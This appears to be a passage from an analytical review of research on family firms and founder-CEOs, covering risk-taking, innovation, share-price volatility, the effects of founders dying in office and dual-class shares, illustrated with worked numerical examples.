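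The claim that families are less willing than other owners to give up control is falsifiable, and so is the prediction about generations. Socioemotional wealth is harder to test. Gomez-Mejia and colleagues inferred it from who owned and ran the mill rather than measuring it, and acknowledged that inferring motives from archives was a limitation. If the only sign of a family's attachment to its mill is that it refused to join the cooperative, attachment cannot explain the refusal.

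Their account also implies that founder-run mills, which held on to control most firmly, would run the greatest business risks. But they found no significant differences between the three groups of family mills on any measure of business risk. They suggest that many founders had started mills because they had no other way to earn a living, not because they had spotted an opportunity. This explanation may be right, but they came up with it after seeing the result.

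Later work has widened the theory. *The Bind that Ties* (Gomez-Mejia, Cruz and colleagues, 2011) applies it to five areas of company decisions, from management processes to relations with stakeholders. *Best Among the Worst or Worst Among the Best?* (Gómez-Mejia, Chirico and colleagues, 2022) treats risky decisions as "mixed gambles", which may bring both gains and losses, and compares family firms in financial distress with healthy ones. *Are family owners willing to risk "rocking the boat"?* (Gómez-Mejía, Chirico and colleagues, 2025) adds a psychological theory, which distinguishes people who see the world as largely fixed from those who think they can change it, to explain why some family firms seek risk and others avoid it.

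A theory that allows for both bold and cautious families can fit almost any finding, unless researchers measure the families' beliefs separately from their risk-taking. The narrower claim that some owners will accept a higher chance of failure to stay in charge is more useful for predicting what a controller will do. For that purpose, it matters little whether economists call the motive loss aversion or a private benefit.

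### Do family firms spend less on innovation?

The same motive might discourage innovation. Developing new technology often means hiring outside specialists and giving them considerable freedom. Gomez-Mejia and colleagues ask whether families innovate less because they fear losing control rather than money. The evidence on how much families innovate is mixed.

Anderson, Duru and Reeb (2012), in *Investment policy in family controlled firms*, found that family firms devoted less capital to long-term investment than firms with widely spread ownership. When they did invest, they preferred physical assets to research and development. They also received fewer patent citations (references to their patents in later ones) for each dollar of R&D. Anderson and colleagues conclude that families of every type they studied prefer lower risk. A factory is usually a safer investment than a research project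 because it can be sold if the plan fails. A family can also supervise a building project more easily than a laboratory.

Gomez-Mejia and colleagues cite similar evidence from Canada, a 2000 study by Morck, Stangeland and Yeung in which companies controlled by heirs spent less on R&D than others of the same age and size in the same industry.

*Doing more with less* (Duran, Kammerlander and colleagues, 2015) reached a more favourable conclusion about family firms. It is a meta-analysis that combined the results of 108 studies from 42 countries into an overall estimate. It compared innovation input, which is the money, equipment and other resources a company devotes to new opportunities, with innovation output, which is the result, such as new products, sales from them, patents or patent citations (Kammerlander, 2015, *Three Essays on Innovation in Family Firms*). Family firms had lower input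 and higher output than other firms, so they appeared to get more from each unit they spent.

| Who runs the family firm | Innovation input, compared with other firms | Innovation output, compared with other firms |
|---|---|---|
| All family firms together | Lower | Higher |
| A later-generation family member | Lower, by a wider margin | Higher, by a wider margin |
| The founder | Higher | Lower |

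The result for founders surprised Duran and colleagues, who had expected higher output. It could mean that founders waste money on favourite projects. But founders also often run young companies, whose research may not yet have produced patents or sales, and they may choose harder problems. A comparison of averages cannot separate these explanations.

Family firms spent even less on innovation in countries that protected minority shareholders well, which Kammerlander calls counter-intuitive. John and colleagues had argued that better protection reduces insiders' excess caution, which would imply more spending. Family firms' advantage in output was larger in countries with a better-educated workforce.

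Kammerlander also summarises interviews at 41 Sardinian wineries, which suggest one way a founder can influence innovation long after retiring. In some families, the stories relatives told each other centred on the founder. Those families tended to consider only what the founder would have done, left decisions to the older generation, and innovated rarely and late. Families whose stories were about shared values gave younger members more say and innovated more. This is a possible mechanism, but the sample is small and limited to one trade on one island, so it can't show how common the pattern is.

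### Later evidence on innovation and expansion

The claim that family firms do more with less has since weakened. In a review of research on family-firm innovation, Kraiczy and Hack point out that the meta-analysis includes only studies published up to 2012, so it missed a period of rapid growth in the field.

Block, Hansen and Steinmetz (2023), in *Are Family Firms Doing More Innovation Output With Less Innovation Input?*, reproduced the original result using the original method. When they extended the analysis, they found only a weak negative effect of family ownership on innovation input and no effect on innovation output. FORRT's online catalogue of replications lists the outcome as mixed in its entry for the original study, *Doing More with Less*.

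Together with the results of Anderson and colleagues, this makes the lower spending more credible than the higher output, though the difference in spending is probably small. Company accounts may exaggerate it, because a small family firm whose engineers improve a machine between orders may report no R&D and still sell a new product, making the firm look remarkably efficient.

More recent meta-analyses have looked at who runs family firms as well as who owns them. *Non-family Managers and Innovation in Family Firms* (2025) combines 213 estimates from 101 studies. Family firms with managers from outside the family innovated more. The relationship was stronger for innovation input than for output, and weaker where the first generation was still in control. The link between outside managers and innovation fits the suggestion that families hold back on innovation to keep control, since a family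 that has already shared authority has less to protect. But a family that wants to innovate will also look for outside managers, so the plan to spend more may have led to the hiring.

Expanding abroad is another kind of venture, and it often requires giving authority to people outside the family. *Family governance and home country's family collectivism in internationalization* (2026), a meta-analysis covering 33,493 family firms, found that those with a family CEO or more relatives on the board expanded abroad less. This tendency was weaker in countries with strong family ties. Firms controlled by later generations expanded abroad more, whatever the culture.

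On this measure later generations were bolder than founders, but Duran and colleagues found that family firms with founder-CEOs spent more on innovation than those with later-generation CEOs. An heir may be willing to open a sales office abroad but not to pay for a new laboratory. Research on family firms therefore doesn't consistently show that either founders or heirs take more risk, and a founder's record on one kind of venture is a poor guide to how they will approach another.

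## Large US firms with powerful founder-CEOs and their extreme results

European owners with all their wealth in one company tended to keep its profits steady, but large American companies run by their founders have more volatile share prices and profits than other firms. Adams, Almeida and Ferreira, in *Powerful CEOs and Their Impact on Corporate Performance* (2005), attribute this to how many people take part in decisions rather than to a taste for risk.

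### Why groups produce fewer extremes

Even honest and capable executives misjudge projects. When several of them have to compromise, their errors partly cancel out. Suppose each executive's estimate of a project's value has an error with a standard deviation of $20 million, and the errors are unrelated. The average of five estimates then has a standard deviation of $8.9 million (20/√5). But colleagues often share blind spots. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation falls only to $15.5 million, and if they all defer to the founder, the group's estimate is no better than the founder's alone.

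Approvals work similarly. Adams and colleagues build on models by the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz, in which a project goes ahead only if several fallible people approve it. Suppose half of all proposals are good, and each executive approves 80% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones. A bad project loses $10 million.

| | One executive decides | Two must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Good projects approved | 80% | 64% |
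| Bad projects approved | 30% | 9% |
| Average result per proposal, if a good project earns $10m | $2.5m | $2.75m |
| Standard deviation | $7.0m | $5.4m |
| Average result per proposal, if a good project earns $20m | $6.5m | $5.95m |
| Standard deviation | $11.5m | $9.9m |

Requiring a second approval makes results steadier whether good projects earn $10 million or $20 million. It raises the average result in the first case but lowers it in the second, because the pair turns down too many good projects. The theory therefore predicts that powerful CEOs will have more variable results, but not whether those results will be better or worse on average.

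*Moderation in Groups* (Adams and Ferreira, 2010) compared individuals' and betting pools' guesses about when the ice on Alaska's Tanana River would break up. The pools' guesses varied less, included fewer extreme dates and were closer to the historical pattern. Pools may have moderated their members' opinions, or people with extreme opinions may have been less likely to join one. In some psychology experiments, however, discussion pushed groups towards riskier or more extreme choices, so a management team doesn't automatically restrain its leader.

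### Measuring a CEO's power

Adams and colleagues define a powerful CEO as one who can consistently influence key decisions despite opposition from other executives. They could not observe those arguments, so they used three signs of power:

- The CEO is one of the company's founders.
- The CEO is the only company executive on the board, so no colleague has a comparable position from which to disagree.
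- The CEO is both chairman and president, or is chairman of a company with no president or chief operating officer. A separate president is often the CEO's chosen successor and takes part in major decisions.

The sample was 336 companies from the 1998 Fortune 500, excluding financial firms and utilities, with data from 1992 to 1999. The researchers predicted each company's monthly share return from the movement of the whole market. They then tested whether the prediction errors were larger at companies with powerful CEOs, after controlling for size, age, debt, industry, the CEO's shareholding and other factors. Separately, they compared how much each company's results varied over the whole period.

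| Sign of power | Share of yearly observations | Larger errors in predicted share returns | More volatile share returns over the period | More volatile return on assets over the period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founder is CEO | 9% | 18.5% | 22% | about 40% |
| CEO is the only executive on the board | 29% | 4.6% | 7%* | about 30% |
| CEO holds the top titles | 41% | about 2%* | 5%* | about 27% |

*Increases are relative to the sample average. An asterisk marks estimates that are not statistically significant. Those in the last column are significant only at the 10% level.*

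Companies with powerful CEOs had both unusually good and unusually bad results. On an index combining the three signs of CEO power, average monthly returns (after subtracting the part due to the market) were about twice as spread out among companies with the most powerful fifth of CEOs as among those with the least powerful fifth. Companies with powerful CEOs did not perform worse on average, and those run by founders had higher profits and market values.

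### Is it power, or something else about founders?

The founder result is the strongest, but founder status is the least precise measure of power. A founder may differ from a professional CEO in skill, ambition or knowledge of the business, and any of these could make results more extreme. Being the only executive on the board is a more direct sign that one person decides, but its effect is smaller and less consistent. In a test based on yearly errors in predicted return on assets, its estimated effect was slightly negative, though not significant. So the study's evidence that founder-led companies have extreme results is stronger than its evidence that concentrated decision-making is the reason.

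The industry comparison supports the explanation based on power. Ratings of how much freedom managers have in each industry came from a panel of academics and were extrapolated to industries the panel did not rate. All three signs of power were associated with more volatile share returns in industries where managers had wide discretion, such as industrial machinery, but made almost no difference where managers had little, such as petroleum and coal products. Frontier labs would probably count as high-discretion firms because their products change quickly, although large commitments to buy computing power may leave their managers less room to change course.

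Power over the board alone did not seem to affect how much results varied. CEOs took part in selecting directors in 40% of the yearly observations, and their companies' results varied no more than others'. One possible reason is that outside directors rarely take part in daily decisions and depend on the CEO for information. If so, executives who can argue with a founder may moderate decisions more than a formally independent board does.

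Volatile results might also lead to powerful CEOs, for example if a company in crisis gives one person more authority. Adams and colleagues found that when a CEO became the only executive on the board, very high or very low share returns tended to follow, but extreme returns did not lead to that change. They could not usefully run this test for founders because founder status changed in only 1% of yearly observations.

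When Adams and colleagues used the number of founders and whether they had died as instruments, the estimated effect of a founder-CEO on share volatility rose from 2.1 to 8.9 percentage points. Average volatility was 9.4. They conclude that the ordinary estimate of 2.1 may be too low. But an effect that nearly doubles volatility is hard to believe, and it may partly reflect company age.

Another problem is that the sample includes only firms in the 1998 Fortune 500, so companies that failed earlier in the decade are missing. Adams and colleagues argue that this hides some of the worst results under powerful CEOs, which would make their estimates too low. The sample also favours young founder-led companies that grew quickly enough to reach the list, which could inflate founders' average performance.

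### What founder-CEOs spend money on

Fahlenbrach (2009), in *Founder-CEOs, Investment Decisions, and Stock Market Performance*, studied 2,327 large listed US firms between 1992 and 2002, 361 of which had a founder as CEO at some point. Share volatility averaged 50% at founder-led firms and 38% at the others. This raw gap partly reflects age, since the median founder-led firm was 20 years old and the median other firm was 42.

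His most useful comparison is between the same company before and after a founder hands over to a successor. R&D spending was higher under the founder by about 1.2% of assets, which is 22% of the average. Capital spending was higher by 2.4% of assets, or 38% of the average, but this estimate is only weakly significant. The comparison cannot separate the founder's effect from other changes around the time of the handover, such as a maturing market with fewer opportunities to invest.

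Fahlenbrach also used instruments, including whether the company bore a founder's name when it went public and whether it dated from before 1940. With these instruments, he estimated that founder-CEOs spent more than other CEOs by 5.4% of assets on R&D and 15.5% of assets on capital projects. The second figure is two and a half times the average company's total capital spending. The regressions did not control for company age, so the pre-1940 instrument may have captured differences between young and old firms.

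Founder-CEOs also made more of their acquisitions in their own industry, about 61% compared with 53% for other CEOs. After controls, they made roughly 46% more of these acquisitions, but the total value of their acquisitions relative to company size was no different, so each deal was smaller on average. Buying in a familiar industry makes good use of a founder's expertise, but it also leaves the company more exposed to a slump in that industry. Managers of a widely held firm might prefer to diversify to protect their jobs. Investors did not react badly to founders' acquisitions, which is some evidence that founders were not simply building empires.

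Other studies are less consistent on R&D. *Do external founder CEOs place strategic emphasis on innovation?* (Osses, von Nitzsch and Engelen, 2024) summarises earlier work in which Paik and Woo found R&D intensity 8.4% higher under founders, while Miller and colleagues found that founders pursued growth more actively without spending more on R&D. It also describes a study of cable television operators by Souder and colleagues, which found that founders at first expanded more aggressively than other CEOs but became less aggressive over their tenure.

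Osses and colleagues studied 789 S&P 500 companies from 2000 to 2019 by analysing the language of their investor communications and patent applications. The 98 CEOs who had founded a different company emphasised innovation less than both founders running their own companies and professional CEOs. If founders were bolder only because of their personalities, one might expect the boldness to follow them to the next job. The result suggests that a founder's position in their own company also matters, though 98 CEOs is a fairly small group. This is about as close as the research comes to the large technology companies of 2024 to 2026, but the data end in 2019 and cover companies in every industry.

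### Did the return premium last?

An investor who bought equal amounts of every founder-led company in Fahlenbrach's sample each year from July 1993 to December 2002 would have earned 8.3% a year more than a standard benchmark that adjusts for market movements, company size, valuation and recent price trends. Weighting the companies by market value gives 10.7%. The premium was 4.4% after controlling for industry, the CEO's shareholding and many other characteristics. Buying equal amounts of only the non-technology companies would still have beaten the benchmark by 5.8% a year.

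The premium is surprising, because anyone can look up whether a CEO founded the company. If founders reliably made companies more valuable, share prices should already have reflected it, leaving no premium. Fahlenbrach considered whether the premium compensated investors for founders' riskier growth strategies, but adding measures of investment reduced it only from 0.37 to 0.32 percentage points a month. He also found no evidence that founder-led firms kept reporting better profits than comparable companies.

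The most plausible remaining explanation for the premium is the period, 1993–2002. Most of those years were an economic expansion that rewarded heavy investment, and Fahlenbrach asked whether the premium would survive a recession. He also cites a study by Jayaraman and colleagues of 47 founder-led companies from 1980 to 1991, which found no overall effect on returns. More recently, *The rise of the founder CEO firms*, by the asset manager Schroders, found that results differed by industry. Founder-led companies in some industries had faster revenue growth but no better share returns, while those in hardware and semiconductors invested more conservatively and generally outperformed. The report is weaker evidence than independent research because Schroders invests in stocks, but it doesn't suggest a general premium either. The returns of 1993–2002 may therefore not apply to founder-led companies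 today.

### Overconfidence

Founders may also take risks without realising how large they are. Lee, Hwang and Chen (2017), in *Are founder CEOs more overconfident than professional CEOs?*, tested this at S&P 1500 companies from 2008 to 2012. They define overconfidence as thinking one's abilities, judgments or prospects are better than they are, and underestimating risk. They measured it in four ways:

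- **Tweets.** The fraction of negative words in the CEO's personal posts on Twitter.
- **Earnings calls.** The tone of the CEO's statements when discussing results with investors.
- **Forecasts.** Whether management's predictions of earnings turned out to be too high.
- **Stock options.** Whether the CEO held on to options that they could have exercised at a profit.

To see how the options measure works, suppose a CEO can buy a million shares at $20 when the market price is $50. The CEO could exercise the options, sell the shares and gain $30 million. If the CEO waits and the price falls to $30, the gain shrinks to $10 million. A CEO whose wealth already depends on the company has good reason to take the money and diversify, so waiting suggests that the CEO believes the shares are undervalued.

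Founders appeared more overconfident on all four measures. They used fewer negative words, issued more forecasts that were too high and were more likely to act as if their shares were undervalued. Lee and colleagues also found that investors seemed unaware of the bias. If so, investors may pay too much for founder-led companies, which would tend to reduce later returns.

Optimistic language may be salesmanship rather than overconfidence, and few executives tweet. *Executive Tweets* identified only 548 CEOs and chief financial officers of S&P 1500 companies on Twitter from 2011 to 2018. Forecasts are more convincing because researchers can compare them with results. *What Is CEO Overconfidence?* (Kaplan, Sorensen and Zakolyukina, 2020) compared the options measure with detailed assessments of CEOs' personalities. CEOs who held their options too long had many of the traits usually associated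 with overconfidence, but they also scored lower on general ability. The same was true of measures based on earnings forecasts. A CEO who looks overconfident may therefore just be worse at forecasting.

Overconfidence could make a cautious founder take more risk. The project described earlier would either raise a company's value by 60% or cut it by 40%. A founder with logarithmic utility and all their wealth in the company would refuse it at even odds, but would accept it if they believed the chance of success was more than about 52%. Overestimating the odds by a few percentage points could therefore lead them to accept a project they would otherwise reject.

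Shareholders may still benefit from some optimism. Deshmukh, Goel and Howe (2021), in *When Do Optimistic CEOs Enhance Firm Value?*, estimate that optimism adds about 17–23% to a company's value, with greater benefits at risky firms and in competitive industries. They also measure optimism by how CEOs exercise their options, so the ability problem applies here. The estimates exclude harm to people outside the company.

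### How a cautious owner can run a volatile company

The American results seem to conflict with the finding that undiversified owners run steadier companies. But a person's wealth affects how much risk they want, while the way a company makes decisions affects how many of that person's mistakes get through. If the two sources of volatility are unrelated, they combine as follows:

total volatility = √(chosen risk² + decision errors²)

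For example, an owner who decides alone might choose a business with a volatility of 3 percentage points and make uncorrected errors with a volatility of 4. If the two are independent, total volatility is 5 points, the square root of 3² + 4². A management team might choose a riskier business with a volatility of 4 points but catch more mistakes, so that errors have a volatility of only 2. Its total is about 4.5 points, so the owner's results are more volatile even though the owner chose the less risky business.

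Faccio and colleagues mostly compare controllers of private European companies with one another, so their results show the effect of those owners' other investments. The American studies compare founders with professional CEOs at large listed companies, and their results combine the effect of who is in charge with other differences between founders and their successors.

Many of the American founders were probably undiversified too. The median founder-CEO in Fahlenbrach's sample owned 6.7% of the company, and the median founder-led company was worth about $850 million. At those medians, the stake would be worth about $57 million, probably most of the founder's fortune. Their companies were still more volatile, so either the founders' caution was too weak to offset the effects of deciding alone, or they were not very cautious. The first explanation fits the European data, where the effect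 of diversification almost disappeared among listed companies.

American CEOs with the largest stakes may be somewhat more cautious. Adams and colleagues estimate that share volatility rises with the CEO's stake up to about 21% of the company and then falls. But the average CEO owned only 2%, so few companies were above that level and the estimated fall may not be reliable.

This reasoning predicts the most extreme results where a founder has a large fortune outside the company and nobody inside can overrule them, because neither personal caution nor disagreement would hold them back. Neither group of studies isolates that combination, because the European studies lack data on how owners and managers reached decisions, and the American studies lack data on what else the founders owned.

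## Founders who die in office

Fahlenbrach's comparison of companies before and after a founder's handover also reflected other changes at the time. Economists use deaths in accidents such as car crashes to isolate the founder's effect, because neither the founder nor the board chose the timing.

### How close to random a death is

For *Good and Bad CEOs* (2023), Jenter, Matveyev and Roth searched news reports and company filings for chief executives of listed US companies who died in office between 1980 and 2012. Their May 2026 revision, renamed *Heterogeneous CEO Death Effects*, covers 449 deaths. They class 152 as sudden because there were no earlier reports of poor health. Car accidents and plane crashes are the clearest cases, and heart attacks and strokes are common. The other 297 followed an illness, most often cancer.

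Business trouble might still contribute to a death, for example through stress. Jenter and colleagues left out ten suicides for this reason. They also checked share returns over the two years before each sudden death and found no sign that the companies had been doing badly.

Fitzgerald (2022), in *'Til death do us part*, ran a similar check on 212 founder-CEOs of US companies who died or had to step down because of illness between 1981 and 2011. Earlier patents, acquisitions and finances did not predict which companies would lose their founder. Death or illness also limited the board's choice of successor. In over four-fifths of cases the company had no other surviving founder, so a non-founder had to take over.

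The date of a death is close to random, but founders who die in office are not a random sample of founders. The median chief executive in Jenter and colleagues' sample was 62 and had held the job for 14 years. Fitzgerald's founders were about six years older than the founders of the similar companies he used for comparison. A founder whom the board removed at 45 would not be in the data. The companies were also mostly small. Median assets in Jenter and colleagues' sample were $92 million, although their list includes Apple and McDonald's.

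In Fitzgerald's data, a founder's daughter who took over would count as a professional CEO, the same as an executive hired from a rival. The founder's votes may also pass to the family, so the deaths are good evidence of what happens when a founder stops running a company, but weaker evidence of what happens when a founder loses control of it.

### Two estimates of the effect on patents

Lee, Kim and Bae (2020), in *Founder CEOs and innovation*, studied listed US companies whose chief executives died suddenly between 1979 and 2002. They measured innovation by the number of patents, weighted by how often later patents cited each one. Replacing a founder with a professional CEO was associated with a 43.8% fall in this measure, even after controlling for R&D spending.

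This estimate comes from only 65 companies, 23 of them with founder-CEOs, according to a review of earlier work by Osses and colleagues. The other 42 lost a chief executive who was not a founder. Comparing the two groups helps separate the effect of losing a founder from the disruption that any sudden death causes.

With 23 founders, the margin of error is bound to be wide. If an estimated fall of 43.8% only just passed the usual 5% test of statistical significance, its 95% confidence interval would run from zero to about 68%. If it only just passed the stricter 1% test, the interval would run from about 13% to 64%. (Both ranges assume that the estimate comes from a model in logarithms, as is usual for patent counts.)

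Fitzgerald's estimate is much smaller. He paired each of his 212 companies with the one closest in total assets among founder-led companies in the same industry whose founders stayed for at least three more years. After the founder's departure, the number of patents the company developed itself fell by about 10% relative to its pair. The estimate is significant at the 5% level, so the plausible range runs from close to zero to a little under 20%. Most of the decline came three or more years after the change, which makes sense because research takes time to produce patents.

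| | Lee and colleagues | Fitzgerald |
|---|---|---|
| Founders who left | 23 | 212 |
| Reason | Sudden death | Death or illness |
| Comparison | Companies that lost a non-founder CEO | Companies whose founder stayed |
| Number of patents | −18.3% | About −10% |
| Citations | −43.8% (citation-weighted count) | No significant change in average citations per patent |
| R&D spending | No evidence that founders spent more | No significant change |

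Neither study found the gap in R&D spending that Fahlenbrach had found between founders and their successors. After a founder died, companies spent roughly the same amount on R&D but produced fewer patents.

### Why the estimates differ so much

Part of the gap comes from comparing different measures. Lee and colleagues also estimated an 18.3% fall in the plain number of patents, which is the right comparison for Fitzgerald's 10%. With samples of this size, the two estimates are compatible.

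The samples also cover different industries. Kim describes the companies as tech firms in *From the iPad and the iPhone to a… watch. What happened?*, a short article about the research for general readers. Fitzgerald's companies come from 39 of the 48 industries in a standard classification, and many industries rarely patent anything. If half of a sample never files a patent and the other half files 19% fewer after the founder's death, a model that averages percentage changes across companies would show a fall of only about 10%.

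The larger disagreement is about patent quality. If the number of patents fell by 18.3% and the citation-weighted count by 43.8%, citations per patent must have fallen by roughly 31%, but Fitzgerald found no significant change. Citations are very unevenly spread, so a few patents can determine the result. For example, a company might file 95 patents that receive one citation each and five that receive 40 each, for a total of 295 citations. If it loses two of the five highly cited patents, it has 2% fewer patents and 27% fewer citations. With 23 founders, one or two companies with exceptional patents could strongly influence the estimate.

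Fitzgerald's method may also understate the effect. He controls for the chief executive's age, tenure and shareholding, all of which change when a founder dies. If founders inspire more innovation partly because they have been in charge for decades or own a large stake, these controls remove some of the effect he wants to measure. He also includes departures caused by illness, which could be a problem because a founder who has been ill for months may have neglected research before leaving. But the companies' patents showed no unusual change in the two years before the departure.

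The choice of comparison group should push the estimates in the other direction, making Lee and colleagues' the smaller one if all else were equal. Fitzgerald compares companies that lost a leader to death or illness with companies that kept theirs, so his 10% includes the disruption of the loss. Lee and colleagues compare two groups that both lost a chief executive, which should remove most of that disruption from their estimate.

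The best-supported estimate is a fall of 10% to 20% in the number of patents. Ordinary comparisons of founder-led and other companies give results in a similar range, though they cannot rule out selection. Osses and colleagues cite Kim and Koo's study of S&P 1500 companies, in which founder-CEOs had about 10% more patent applications, and a study by Kannan-Narasimhan and colleagues, in which powerful founder-CEOs released 22% more patents. The 43.8% figure is possible for companies that depend heavily on a few inventions, but it is too uncertain to apply more widely.

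### Hits, flops and departing inventors

The spread in patent quality is better evidence of founders' risk-taking than the number of patents, which doesn't measure risk. Lee and colleagues found that founder-led companies were more likely to produce both the most cited and the least cited patents. They also produced more "explorative" patents. Kim infers that founders are comfortable with risky research, while professional CEOs favour safer development work.

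This fits the extreme results that Adams and colleagues found at companies with powerful CEOs. Founders and other CEOs had about the same research budget, so the founders apparently took more risk by choosing riskier projects.

However, Lee and colleagues also found that inventors left after a professional CEO replaced a founder. Kim suggests that many had joined because of the founder's vision and moved to more innovative firms rather than work on incremental improvements. Losing the most original inventors would reduce the number and variety of patents even if the new chief executive approved the same risky projects. Part of the founder's effect may come from attracting and keeping these inventors. A frontier lab could lose researchers in the same way if they joined to work with its founder.

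In Fitzgerald's data on senior managers, by contrast, companies that kept their founder were almost twice as likely to lose an executive in a given year as those with a professional CEO. Founders also ran smaller top teams, with about five executives on average, roughly one fewer than their successors had. Founders may be better at keeping inventors than at keeping fellow executives, who have to share decisions with them. The smaller, less stable teams also fit the account that attributes volatility to having fewer people who can correct the chief executive.

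### How successors made up for it

The companies with new chief executives produced fewer patents, but Fitzgerald found no significant difference in return on assets or overall value between companies that lost their founder and those that kept one. He attributes this to three things that professional CEOs did differently.

In any given year, successors were 50% more likely than founders to make an acquisition. In the five days around the announcement of a deal, their companies' share prices rose by an average of 2.1% relative to what the market's movement would predict, while those of founder-led buyers fell by 0.3%. Some of the acquisitions brought in technology, and the number of patents acquired from outside rose by 9%.

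That increase does not cancel the 10% fall in internal patents, because the two percentages apply to different totals. A company that develops 100 patents a year and buys ten would develop ten fewer and buy about one more. If the successors made up the lost value, they must have done so mainly in other ways, such as by making better acquisitions overall.

Companies run by successors also borrowed more, with debt ratios about 12% higher than those of founder-led companies, so by this measure they took more risk. Fitzgerald suggests that founders may keep debt low because they value control or want good relations with lenders. Borrowing more can raise a company's value because it reduces the company's tax bill.

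The lack of a significant difference in value does not prove that the two kinds of CEO are equally good. Profits and valuations vary a lot from year to year, so a study of 212 pairs could miss a moderate difference. Share prices in the days around a death are a more precise measure, at least of what investors expected.

### Founders who run someone else's company

In Osses and colleagues' study, CEOs who had founded a different company ("external founders") filed about 51% fewer patents than founders running their own companies. Professional CEOs, who had never founded a company, filed about 28% fewer than those founders. External founders therefore filed about a third fewer patents than professional CEOs.

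The gap was smaller in the language of annual reports. External founders used words about innovation 19% less than founders did, and professional CEOs used them 23% less. External founders therefore talked about innovation at least as much as professional CEOs but patented less. External founders who had once raised money from professional investors looked more like founders, but they make up only about 0.3% of the yearly observations, too few to support much of a conclusion.

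These are correlations, not the result of a natural experiment. A board may hire someone with start-up experience because the company's own research is producing less, in which case the company would have filed fewer patents under any leader. Still, the result fits the evidence on departing inventors, because a founder who moves to another company leaves behind the staff who came to work at the first one.

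### Start-ups that lose a founder

Small companies have fewer ways to make up for losing a founder. *Entrepreneur Death and Startup Performance* (Becker and Hvide, 2022) examined the deaths of nearly 1,500 entrepreneurs in Norway and found large, lasting damage to their companies' growth and profitability. For small start-ups, the main effect was a lower chance of survival. Larger ones tended to survive, but their sales were about 60% lower on average.

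Monash Business School's *Can a company survive the sudden death of an entrepreneur?* describes the data, which cover 73,000 firms founded between 1999 and 2015. The study defines an entrepreneur as anyone who owned at least 10% of a firm at the start, which includes people who only supplied money. The deaths of these investors did less damage than the deaths of founders who worked in the business. Companies more than eight years old also suffered a large and lasting fall in sales after an entrepreneur died.

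Becker and Hvide also compared the deaths of founder and non-founder chief executives. Both cause upheaval, but the founders' deaths did more harm, which suggests that losing the founder mattered more than the difficulty of changing leader.

The loss of an early employee can have this effect too. *Early Joiners and Startup Performance* (Choi, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2023) finds that when a non-founder who had joined a US start-up in its first year died, the company's employment and revenue were lower for at least ten years. When someone who had joined later died, the decline was small and temporary. Some of what people credit to founders may therefore be due to whoever was there when the company worked out how to operate.

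Founders may also make it easier for a young company to change direction. Rice Business' *Founder turnover can leave startups stranded* describes a study of 33,000 US start-ups between 1990 and 2015, which treated a change of industry or location as a sign of a new direction. The researchers compared companies that lost a founder to premature death with similar ones whose founder stayed, and concluded that the loss may make a company less able to change. Changing industry is risky, so this is some evidence that founders take more strategic risk. The evidence is limited to small firms, and a start-up that has just lost its founder may lack the money to change industry or location.

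### Share prices and the founder's age

When a listed company's CEO dies suddenly, its share price changes by the difference investors expect the successor to make. Jenter and colleagues measured this change relative to the whole market over four trading days, starting the day before the announcement. The average fall was small, at 1.03% for founders and 1.01% for other CEOs.

Results varied widely around the average. Across all the sudden deaths, a tenth of companies lost at least 13% of their value in the four days, and another tenth gained at least 11%. For founders, the direction of the change depended on age.

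| Age at death | Founders, October 2016 draft of *Good and Bad CEOs* | Founders, May 2026 version | All CEOs, May 2026 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ages | −3.25% | −1.03% | −1.02% |
| Youngest third (under 59) | −8.82% | −5.92% | −3.38% |
| Oldest third (over 65) | +5.26% | +7.04% | +4.39% |

*Average share returns around sudden deaths, after subtracting the market's return. The 2016 draft used three days and 162 sudden deaths of founders and other CEOs; the 2026 version uses four days and 152.*

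Under the latest estimates, a company worth $500 million loses about $30 million in value when a younger founder dies and gains about $35 million when an older one does. The average effect for all founders shrank by two-thirds between the 2016 and 2026 versions, so it is not a firm finding. The gap between younger and older founders changed much less, from 14 percentage points to 13, and is wider than the gap for CEOs in general.

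These groups are small. Founders made up 40% of the 449 deaths. If their share of sudden deaths was similar, there were about 60 founders, or very roughly 20 in each age group. Only four founders were both over 62 and in the job for less than 14 years, so the data can't separate the effect of a founder's age from that of their time in charge.

Jenter and colleagues attribute the gains to entrenchment. If boards always kept the best available chief executive, a death could not increase a company's value, because a better successor would already have the job. A rise implies that the CEO was either the wrong choice or paid more than they contributed. They found that changes in pay averaged 0.05% of the company's market value a year, too little to explain much of the share price movement. Among CEOs who weren't founders, older ones with short tenures were worth keeping, while the deaths of older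 ones with long tenures tended to raise the share price. Older founders' deaths tended to raise it regardless of tenure, perhaps because being a founder already made them hard to remove.

The gains probably understate how much investors wanted a change. Suppose a company would be worth $100 million if its elderly founder stayed indefinitely and $120 million under a successor. If investors already expect the founder to retire fairly soon, the company might trade at $110 million. When the founder dies, the price rises by 9%, although the company is worth 20% more under the successor than it would be if the founder stayed.

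The gains may also reflect investors' expectation of a takeover bid once a founder who refused to sell the company is gone. On average, companies whose CEOs died suddenly were not acquired more often than similar companies. But this test covers CEOs of all ages, so it doesn't rule out that explanation for companies with older founders.

Investors' reactions also predicted later failures to some extent. Among the third of companies whose shares did worst after the death, the failure rate over the next three years was 8.5 percentage points higher than at similar companies. Among the third whose shares did best, it was 5.7 points lower. Average profitability didn't change, but individual companies' results moved unusually far in both directions, particularly after the death of a founder.

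Shares in the smallest third of companies lost almost 7% on average, while those in the largest third gained 1.6%, which was not statistically significant. Shares in companies that had listed within the past six years lost 4%. This is consistent with the Norwegian results, in which young firms suffered badly when they lost a founder.

This evidence doesn't show whether the older founders had been taking too much risk or too little. The share price would rise if a founder's death ended either an extravagant expansion or a long period of avoiding new ventures. The price also reflects only shareholders' gains and losses, so a founder whose caution had protected customers or neighbours at shareholders' expense would look like one who had stayed too long.

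## Companies with unequal voting shares

Changes in voting rights help separate the effect of a founder's authority from the effect of their skill, which studies of founders' deaths cannot do. A company can adopt or abandon dual-class shares while the same people keep running it. Researchers have used these changes, and simpler comparisons between dual-class and single-class companies, to study whether extra votes affect what a company is worth, how much it invents and how much risk it takes.

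### How common dual-class listings have become

*The Governance of Dual-Class Firms* (Adams and Ferreira, 2026) estimates that about 10% of the companies that went public in the US in 2000 had dual-class shares, compared with about 35% in 2025. *Initial Public Offerings* (Ritter, 2026) gives 41.1% for 2025, or 37 of 90 companies. Adams and Ferreira took their classifications from Ritter's database, so the figures differ because they cover different sets of companies.

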